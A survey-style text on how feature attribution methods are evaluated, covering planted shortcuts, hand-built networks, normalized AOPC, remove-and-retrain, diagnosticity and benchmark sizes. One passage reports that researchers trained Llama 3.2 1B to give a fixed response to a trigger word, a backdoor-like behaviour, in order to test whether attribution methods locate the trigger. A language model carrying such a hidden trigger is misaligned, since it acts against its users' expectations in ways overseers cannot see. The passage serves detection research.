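For text, Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, labeled them positive or negative at random, and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. It put 8.6% of its attention weight on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

They then made the articles match the label in only one half of each review, so that those in the other half were decoys. When the decoys came first, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the decoys received about 12.6%. A likely reason is that the LSTM reads the text in both directions and mixes information between words before attention weighs them. The weight on "hops" may therefore include information from a nearby "the", so it is misleading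 to read it as a score for "hops" alone.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. Without decoys, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, except that one model at the lowest selection rate tended to pick the first few words of the review. With decoys, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed informative articles and selected decoys. The selection must include something the classifier uses, but it can also include many words that don't affect the classification.

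### Word shortcuts in otherwise ordinary texts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) left the original texts and labels largely unchanged. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, inserting invented words that determined the label. In the simplest version, one invented word determines the label. In the "context" version, the word counts only if a second invented word is also present, and in the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of two invented words comes first. For the two-word versions, they also inserted single invented words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone would not predict the label.

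Before scoring any method, they ran two checks on a test set where every text contained the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%. On their ordinary task, the models trained on the mixed data lost at most 0.6 points on average.

The score is the share of a method's top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, looking at one word for the simplest version and two for the others. These are the results on IMDb reviews:

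| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

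A method that scores perfectly on the one-word shortcut can do much worse on the others. Input × gradient on the LSTM, for example, drops from 1.00 to 0.35. Results also don't carry over from one architecture to another. The L2 gradient is the best choice for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM on two-word shortcuts. Averaging the gradient values does badly throughout, and Bastings and colleagues blame it for an earlier result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who had found planted words in only 12 to 13% of cases. All these figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences in the table should be disregarded.

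### The price of planting

Planting a feature in a dataset produces as many test examples as needed, each with a known answer, without manual annotation. But it requires training many models. Zhou and colleagues trained about 320 networks for the image experiments alone, because each combination of feature, region and labelling needs its own network. There must also be enough data for the model to learn the feature. With 2,000 training images, 30 of the first 100 networks fell short of 95% accuracy, and a tester has to discard such networks or accept a doubtful ground truth.

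The inputs are also less natural, since no real review uses only "the" and invented words have no meaning outside the test. The larger worry is that people want to explain a different model from the one that passes the check.

### A network that ignored the objects in the centre

High accuracy may not show that a network uses all the features designed to be the correct explanation. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image were meant to be the correct explanation, and the network classified the images with 100% accuracy. They then split each image in two. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the halves with only the edge object, but fell to 50%, which is chance,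 on those with only the central object. An attribution method that highlighted only the edge objects would have been right about the network but would have lost marks when scored against the designed ground truth.

The underlying problem, known as the Rashomon effect, is that many models can be equally accurate while using different information. Training on only two images is an extreme case. Either object was enough to identify the class, so the network could be accurate without learning both. But the same problem applies to larger datasets with redundant features.

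This problem affects some planted tests more than others. The test by Zhou and colleagues is fairly safe when the labels are random, because nothing outside the planted region can help the network, and credit assigned anywhere inside the region counts as correct. The two-word shortcuts are more vulnerable. Every text in the verification set contains the complete shortcut, so a BERT model that used only the word that determines the label would also get 100%. The single words scattered through the training data discourage this, but neither they nor the verification accuracy rules it out. Measuring accuracy on texts with only one of the two words would rule it out.

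*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) runs a greater risk of penalising correct explanations. It places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and takes the whole shape as the ground truth. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they probably use the shape. But a network might recognise a triangle by its corners, and a method that correctly highlighted the corners would then score lower for leaving out the rest.

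### Setting the weights by hand

The remedy in AttributionLab is to build the network as well as the data. The task is to name the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. The network relies on a standard operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = 127 from the result for i = 126 gives 1 only when x is exactly 127. A colour is three such numbers, say 255, 127 and 0. Three of these detectors, added together with 2 subtracted, give 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters, and all the pixels of one colour matter equally. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights.

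Developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for any network of a certain type. Zhang and colleagues call their test a sanity check because failure on one network refutes that claim, while success leaves all other networks untested. A hand-built network is also a biased sample because it does not fully resemble a trained one, and theirs covers images but not transformers.

The pass mark was an F1 of 0.5, and several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated gradients failed when its path started from a black image but passed when it started from the true background, a very dark grey. LIME, which groups pixels into segments before scoring them, failed with one segmentation program and passed with two others. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the predicted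 colour.

Integrated gradients may have failed partly because of how the correct score was defined, since that score depends on the starting point, as in Sarpong and Commey's example of multiplied inputs. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the same effect in simulated data with a simple sum. When a variable equals 2 and its average is also 2, it scores 2 if the starting point is zero but 0 if the starting point is its average.

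Zhang and colleagues also used their network to test removal scores. They ranked methods by the known ground truth and by an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of their scores. The rank correlation was 0.42, but it fell to 0.02 when they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks tend to. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. These drops support the suspicion that removal tests partly measure how strange the altered input looks.

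In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran the same tasks on hand-built and trained networks, including one task in which some features cancel others. On the hand-built networks, one version of LIME had a smaller error than integrated gradients (0.092 against 0.175). On the trained networks the order was reversed (0.113 against 0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes gradients to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. The ground truth fits the trained networks less exactly because they were imperfect, but the results still show that a ranking from hand-built networks can't be assumed to hold for trained ones.

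The approach works well for checking software. In another of their tests, DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, had an average error of 62.9 when it should have been near zero. The error arose because a popular software library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting that step reduced the error to zero.

### From planted features to ordinary data

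There is some evidence that results with planted words carry over to unaltered texts. When Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT on unaltered texts, L2 gradients mostly did well and averaged input × gradient mostly did badly, as they did with planted words. (Averaging the products ranks words in the same order as summing them, as Bastings and colleagues do.) However, ERASER's removal test favoured LIME, so tests on ordinary data do not give a single result that a planted test could match.

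A more direct success comes from the related field of data attribution, where methods trace a language model's output to training documents instead of words in the input. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark with invented facts planted in the training data. One correction developed on this benchmark improved results on an outside benchmark by a factor of up to 4.9.

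Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), KernelSHAP, which works by deletion, did best on a deletion test with ImageNet photographs. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, it did worse than two other methods when the test repainted or retextured parts in ways the methods had not used. Domeniconi and colleagues compared evaluation metrics on their shapes and on FunnyBirds. Their own metric did best on the shapes but tied with an existing one on the birds. Average Drop, a widely used measure of lost confidence, agreed least with the ground truth on both.

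Scores can vary enormously even when the planted feature stays the same. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The second version obeyed the trigger more reliably but lost more of its general ability. The table gives the share of the total score that fell on the trigger (scores can be negative):

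| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. But the second column alone would make occlusion look flawless, even though it put less than a tenth of the score on the trigger in a model closer to an ordinary one.

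The tester also knows which signal was planted, which a user usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as dependent on a signal if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the target class. Attribution methods found the tag and the stripes when the tester knew to look for them, but were less effective with the blur. They also sometimes indicated dependence in networks that had none. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible signals. Those who had been told were helped only by an explanation in which the user names a concept and measures the network's dependence on it, and only when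 the signal was visible. SmoothGrad, the attribution method tested, did not help them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals. Looking at many explanations together may also help. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) grouped texts by their L2 gradient scores, and one group contained exactly the texts with a planted two-word shortcut. The paper then used the same technique to explore real datasets such as IMDb, where no one has a list of shortcuts to check the results against.

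Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, users train a similar one on data with a planted feature and check whether the chosen method finds it. Failure is a good reason to drop the method or change its settings. Success is most informative when the architecture, the settings and the kind of feature all match the intended use. Bastings and colleagues designed their two-word shortcuts with ratings such as "7 / 10" in mind, so their results are a fair reason to use L2 gradients on a BERT classifier suspected of relying on ratings. The results provide almost no evidence about whether the method would reveal that a classifier relied on review length.

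## Comparing one faithfulness score across models and datasets: the Normalized AOPC study

A removal test needs no planted features or human rationales. It runs on an ordinary model and any labelled dataset, and needs the labels only to train the model, so researchers can compute the same score, usually AOPC, for many models and datasets. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* that comparing these scores across models can be badly misleading. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had made such comparisons, including Resck and colleagues' work on training with human rationales.

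### Perfect explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues begin with two models simple enough to explain exactly. Each takes four inputs that are either 0 or 1 and adds them up with fixed weights:

Model A = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

Model B = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1.0, and the weights are the correct attributions. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in output as the inputs are set to 0 one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. Sufficiency is calculated the same way but starts with the lowest-scored, so the top-scored inputs stay in place longest. Unlike ERASER's version, this AOPC continues until every input is 0 and leaves the starting point out of the average.

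| Model and order of removal | Fall after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| A, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B, lowest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but Model B's has better comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and better sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50), only because Model B relies mostly on one input. Even a flawed explanation of Model B can score higher on comprehensiveness than the perfect one of Model A. If a method wrongly ranks x₄ above x₃ for Model B, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the comprehensiveness is 0.775, still above Model A's 0.75.

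The way a model combines its inputs matters too. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one input of each pair with a model that needs both:

OR model = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Removing x₁ alone does not change the OR model's output but lowers the AND model's by 0.7. Across all removal orders, AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.60 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst ranking of the AND model's inputs therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking of the OR model's.

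### Rescaling by the attainable range

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for this model and this input, and to rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The equation in the paper's main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lower one, as the calculations below do. The perfect explanation of Model A gets (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1, and that of Model B gets (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 1. The flawed explanation of Model B gets 0.77. Sufficiency uses the same limits, and its best value is 0. Dividing by the drop in the model's output when the input is emptied, as Carton and colleagues do, would leave the scores of 0.75 and 0.90 unchanged, because both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0.

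The limits are hard to find because even a 12-word text has about 479 million possible removal orders. Searching them takes fewer model runs than that, since the output depends only on which words are missing, and 12 words have 4,096 subsets. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order word by word and keeps only the most extreme partial orders at each step. They double the number kept, called the beam size, until the limits stop changing. A beam that is too small can miss the true extremes, which makes the range look narrower than it is.

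### Five datasets without rationales

The method doesn't need annotations of evidence, so Edin and colleagues were not limited to datasets that have them. They chose three sentiment datasets, Yelp, IMDb and SST-2, because earlier comparisons between models had often used them. To check whether the findings held beyond sentiment, they added AG-News, which involves classifying news articles by topic, and SNLI, the sentence pairs underlying e-SNLI. They downloaded twelve public classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2, an early generative language model, rather than training their own.

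| Subset | Texts | Median words | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, short | 339 | 5 | Exact and beam search |
| SST-2, short | 66 | 8 | Exact and beam search |
| Yelp, long | 1,000 | 52 | Beam search |
| SST-2, long | 400 | 19 | Beam search |
| IMDb | 1,000 | 132 | Beam search |
| AG-News | 1,000 | 37 | Beam search |
| SNLI | 1,000 | 20 | Beam search |

Computing time determined most of these sizes. The short subsets contain only texts with up to 12 features so that exact limits could be computed, and the cap of 1,000 was a compromise between running time and statistical reliability. SST-2 had only 400 longer texts. On the short subsets, beam search with a beam size of 5 gave almost the same rankings as the exact limits. This supports using beam search for five-word reviews, but computing exact limits for a 132-word review is infeasible, so the only evidence for longer texts is that the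 estimated limits stop changing as the beam grows.

### Which rankings changed

The AOPC limits of real classifiers differ about as much as those of the toy models. On the short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

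Edin and colleagues then ranked the models for each attribution method, and eight attribution methods for each model, before and after normalization. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the before and after rankings, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
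|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, long | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2, long | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Model rankings changed more than method rankings in nine of the ten comparisons, though on SST-2 comprehensiveness the difference is only 0.01. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept the same order. On AG-News comprehensiveness, a correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of model pairs swapped order. The coefficients for AG-News and SNLI are coarse because the study had only three models trained on each dataset, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

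The method rankings are stable partly because normalization, for one model and one text, subtracts one constant and divides by another, which can't change the order of the methods. Their order can change only in the average over texts, because texts with a narrow range count for more after normalization. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalization unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model, although they caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. They recommend it for every comparison between models, including models that differ only in their random seed.

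Large differences remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions.

A random order of removal may also score differently on the two models. In the toy examples, its average normalized comprehensiveness is 0.50 on Models A and B, 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model. A score of 0.60 is therefore well above chance for the OR model but below chance for the AND model. Normalization gives all models the same end points but not the same chance level, so a comparison between models should also report the average score of a random order on each.

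### A week of computing for a thousand long texts

Computing AOPC takes one model run per word, while beam search takes roughly as many runs as the beam size times the square of the number of words. With a beam size of 5 on an A100 processor, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum. At that rate, a thousand 100-word texts would take about 17 hours per model, and a thousand 512-token texts about 167 hours.

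The limits depend only on the model and the text, so one search is enough for any number of attribution methods. The compute needed is harder to predict when words interact. AG-News texts are short, with a median of 37 words, but they needed a beam size of 1,000. For a text of median length, that is about 1.4 million model runs, slightly more than a 512-token text needs at a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues guess that AG-News classifiers react only when several words are removed together, but they did not test this.

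### From models to datasets

Edin and colleagues compared models on the same dataset but did not compare one model's scores across datasets. The same problem very probably affects comparisons across datasets, because the limits depend on the input as well as the model, and inputs from different datasets differ systematically in length and in how much of the text matters.

Suppose removing one word lowers a classifier's confidence by 0.8, and removing any other word has no effect. In a five-word text, AOPC can range from 0.16 to 0.80, and a random order of removal averages 0.48. In a 100-word text, the range is 0.008 to 0.80, and a random order averages 0.40. A random order is equally uninformative for both texts, but it scores higher on the shorter one. After normalization, it averages 0.50 on both.

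Cutting every text into the same number of steps solves a smaller part of the problem, because the attainable scores still depend on how the model uses the input. ERASER takes this approach with its percentage bins, as does *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents as both text and images.

Comparisons between versions of one model can have the same problem. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses AOPC-based comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. Removing layers may also change the attainable range, which would shift the raw scores even if the explanations were equally good.

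### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Normalization does not resolve an older objection to removal tests, that a model's confidence may fall because the altered input is unlike its training data. The search for limits may make this worse, since it selects the removals that change the output most. Edin and colleagues saw a possible case with GPT-2, which has no mask token. They replaced words with the end-of-text token, and GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar on SNLI. They suspect that an end-of-text token in mid-sentence changes the output whichever word it replaces.

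Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on altered photographs.

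Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses an attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image. It then replaces the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, accuracy fell quickly without retraining even when a ranking put the useless features first, so the ranking seemed to work. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the test began removing informative features.

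On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random scores, although all three had looked effective without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better, but squaring its noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, helped a great deal.

ROAR takes a lot of computation because it needs a full training set, and the attribution method has to explain every example in it. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images, and two smaller collections with 75,750 and 47,386. They tested 18 attribution methods and also tried the reverse procedure of keeping the top pixels, which took 540 modified datasets and, with five training runs on each, 2,700 trained networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features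 with Predictive Information* (2021) both ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images, because it requires so much retraining.

Retraining also produces a different model from the one being explained. If a text contains both "great" and "I really liked it", a faithful method may highlight only "great", the word the original model used, and the retrained model then learns from the other phrase. If a method tends to remove words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, a new model can also learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps. ROAR may favour smooth heat maps too, since *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) analyses ROAR in terms of the information that the altered images still carry about the class, which limits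 the accuracy a retrained network can reach.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addressed redundancy by recomputing the attribution scores after each round of retraining, so that "liked" rises to the top once "great" has been removed. It also proposed a summary score for comparing results across papers, models and tasks. The score is the area between the performance curves for random removal and for the attribution method, divided by the largest possible area, which a method would reach if performance dropped immediately to its level on fully masked texts. By construction, random attribution scores get 0 on every model and dataset, a fixed reference point that normalized AOPC lacks. No attribution method was consistently best on the eight text datasets tested, and the results depended on both model and task. The procedure is impractical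 for slow attribution methods such as SHAP, which would have to explain the whole training set repeatedly, and difficult to apply to large language models.

The purpose of the test determines whether changing the model is acceptable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of a faithfulness score must be justified by the setting, and they examine the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Those reasons must explain the decision of the model that was actually used, so results from a retrained model would be weak evidence there. Such results are more useful to a researcher who wants to know which attribution method generally finds informative features.

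### Training once on incomplete texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute part of the case for ROAR. They argue that when a given trained model loses confidence after a tester removes words, the removal clearly caused the drop. But the model never learned what a gap means, so its reaction depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

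They add a copy of every training text with most of its words randomly removed. The model then learns to handle gaps and needs no retraining, however many removal tests they run. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. They tested explanations on 500 texts from each dataset, with ten trained models of each kind.

Comprehensiveness scores fell sharply for the models that had learned from incomplete texts. On BoolQ, the score for random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one that scores best, fell from 0.558 to 0.316. Hase and colleagues take such falls as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. Edin and colleagues list this work among the comparisons between models that normalization might change. Both can be right, because the best score a search finds is a rough estimate of the upper limit. The score for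 the strongest search that Hase and colleagues tried also fell on BoolQ, from 0.728 to 0.478, so training on incomplete texts apparently lowered the range of attainable scores.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to every degree of masking from 0 to 100%. It applies the method to 16 datasets and adds a statistical test of whether masked texts still differ from what the model was trained on. Attribution methods that themselves work by masking became consistently more faithful. The approach needs only one round of training and tests the same model that people will use. However, the developers must have trained the model this way, so the approach can't be applied to finished classifiers like the twelve that Edin and colleagues downloaded.

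### Whether a metric beats random scores

None of this establishes that a removal score measures faithfulness at all. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a minimum requirement. They paired explanations from real attribution methods with random ones for the same text and counted how often each metric preferred the real one, a share they call diagnosticity. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST, IMDb and AG-News) and two classifiers. These are the averages for BERT:

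| Metric | Real explanation preferred | Model runs per IMDb review |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are added | 73.3% | 193 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 79 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are removed | 66.9% | 193 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

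The last metric does so badly because removing one word seldom changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do best and take little compute. But in almost a quarter of cases, the random explanation scored at least as high on comprehensiveness as the real one.

The test assumes that real attribution methods are more faithful than random scores. Hooker and colleagues found that several were not, at least for images. If that also holds for some methods on text, the test penalizes a metric for correctly ranking random scores above them. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies the idea to natural-language explanations, using model editing to provide grounds for calling one explanation more faithful than another.

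Diagnosticity does not transfer well between studies either. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) obtained only 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, both worse than chance. The datasets are not the main cause of these low scores, since comprehensiveness reached only 0.409 on SST and 0.416 on AG-News, where Chan and colleagues had found about 0.75. Part of the gap may come from Zhao and Aletras's attribution methods, which did not include LIME or leaving out single words, and from their normalized scores, which treat any rise in confidence as zero and so can produce ties.

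Zhao and Aletras proposed softened versions that partly blank out each word according to its attribution score. These reached diagnosticity scores of 0.529 and 0.462, a clear improvement, but a score near one half is weak support for any metric.

### Equal amounts of text

Softer removal created a new problem in comparing methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, so it preserves the output better. On IMDb reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. As expected, random scores got the better soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089.

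Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64 would keep 28% of the words on average, while their square roots, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, would keep 47%. This doesn't change how the method ranks the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text, or removed more than about half for comprehensiveness.

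This makes scores comparable between attribution methods on one dataset, but not between datasets. The unit is how much an all-zero input changes the model's output, and a partly blanked text can change it more. For one of the two language models tested, random attribution scores got a soft comprehensiveness of 1.888 on BoolQ and 0.312 on SST-2. Huang and Chan nevertheless average over five datasets. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, comes first with 0.919, and Value Zeroing is second from last with 0.766. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing comes first with 0.568 and Grad-ELLM scores 0.550.

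## How many test examples are enough: evidence from image benchmarks

Edin and colleagues stopped at 1,000 texts per dataset because normalization is slow, and Atanasova and colleagues could test on only 199 film reviews. Whether these samples are large enough depends on how much the ranking of attribution methods varies between examples. Image researchers have measured this variation in detail, and most of the statistics they use apply equally to text.

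### Treating each image as a judge

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues scored four attribution methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a single convolutional network with 86% accuracy. In the removal tests, they replaced up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels in order of their attribution scores and measured the fall in the network's confidence. The method that did best on one image often did worse on another.

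To measure this inconsistency, they borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different judges rate the same people alike. Here each image acts as a judge, and its verdict is the ranking of the methods on that image. Krippendorff's alpha, mentioned earlier as a measure of agreement between human annotators, is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

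It is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. When no methods tie, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

When two methods are compared and the first wins on a share p of the images, two random images have different winners with probability 2p(1 − p). Chance disagreement is 1/2, so alpha is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Alpha is only 0.04 if the first method wins on 60% of images, 0.36 if it wins on 80%, and 0.64 if it wins on 90%.

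Tomsett and colleagues found these values for their four methods, with 100 pixels replaced in the two removal tests:

| Test | Pixels replaced with the average colour | Pixels replaced with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored pixels removed first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-scored pixels removed first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of scores with falls in confidence | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for a comparison that included an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Without the edge detector, the same test gave 0.37. Adding a method that nearly always ranks last makes the rankings look more consistent, so alpha depends on which methods are compared.

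By a common rule of thumb, an alpha below 0.65 indicates unreliable judges. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a method's overall score poorly predicts how well it will do on future images. Their conclusion holds for single images, but 0.65 is a demanding standard for finding which method is better on average. With two methods, one would have to win on 90% of images for alpha to reach 0.65.

Testing more images makes the average scores more precise but does not raise alpha. In this study, the margins of error for the averages were very small even though scores varied widely between images. A large benchmark can therefore show which method is best on average, but it is little help in deciding which explanation to trust for a new image.

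Rankings can be more consistent than this. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured the share of positive scores that fell on those two. With ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for 10,000 mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet. With VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6. Consistency may also have benefited from the fact that this test removes no pixels. But even a very consistent test can be wrong, and Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score on theirs by highlighting a single pixel.

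### The smallest benchmark with the same winner

In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) compared 12 attribution methods with eight faithfulness metrics on ResNet-50 networks trained for five tasks: recognising birds, cars, aircraft, bowel disease and stages of embryo development. For each task, they took an equal number of images from each class and stopped once they had at least 100 in total. This gave 200 birds, 196 cars, 100 aircraft, 105 bowel images and 112 embryos. The sample size therefore depended on the number of classes, although the bird dataset had 5,794 images outside the training set. Computing time was a reason to keep samples small, because RISE, one of the 12 methods, runs the network on 8,000 randomly masked copies of each image.

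For each metric, they counted how often each method ranked first. The minimum benchmark size is the smallest number of images at which the overall winner has at least a 95% chance of still having the most first places. They divided this number by the size of the full set and averaged the result over datasets and metrics. The calculation was too slow for all 12 methods together, so they ran it within groups of methods. The third column below converts these averages into numbers of images for a set of 200.

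| Methods compared | Minimum size, ordinary training | Out of 200 images | Minimum size, best modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that use gradients or similar backward passes | 25.8% | 52 | 22.7% |
| Four that build heat maps from late layers, such as GradCAM | 47.3% | 95 | 28.5% |
| Four that alter the input, including RISE | 70.0% | 140 | 54.8% |
| One from each group: Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad | 81.1% | 162 | 72.4% |

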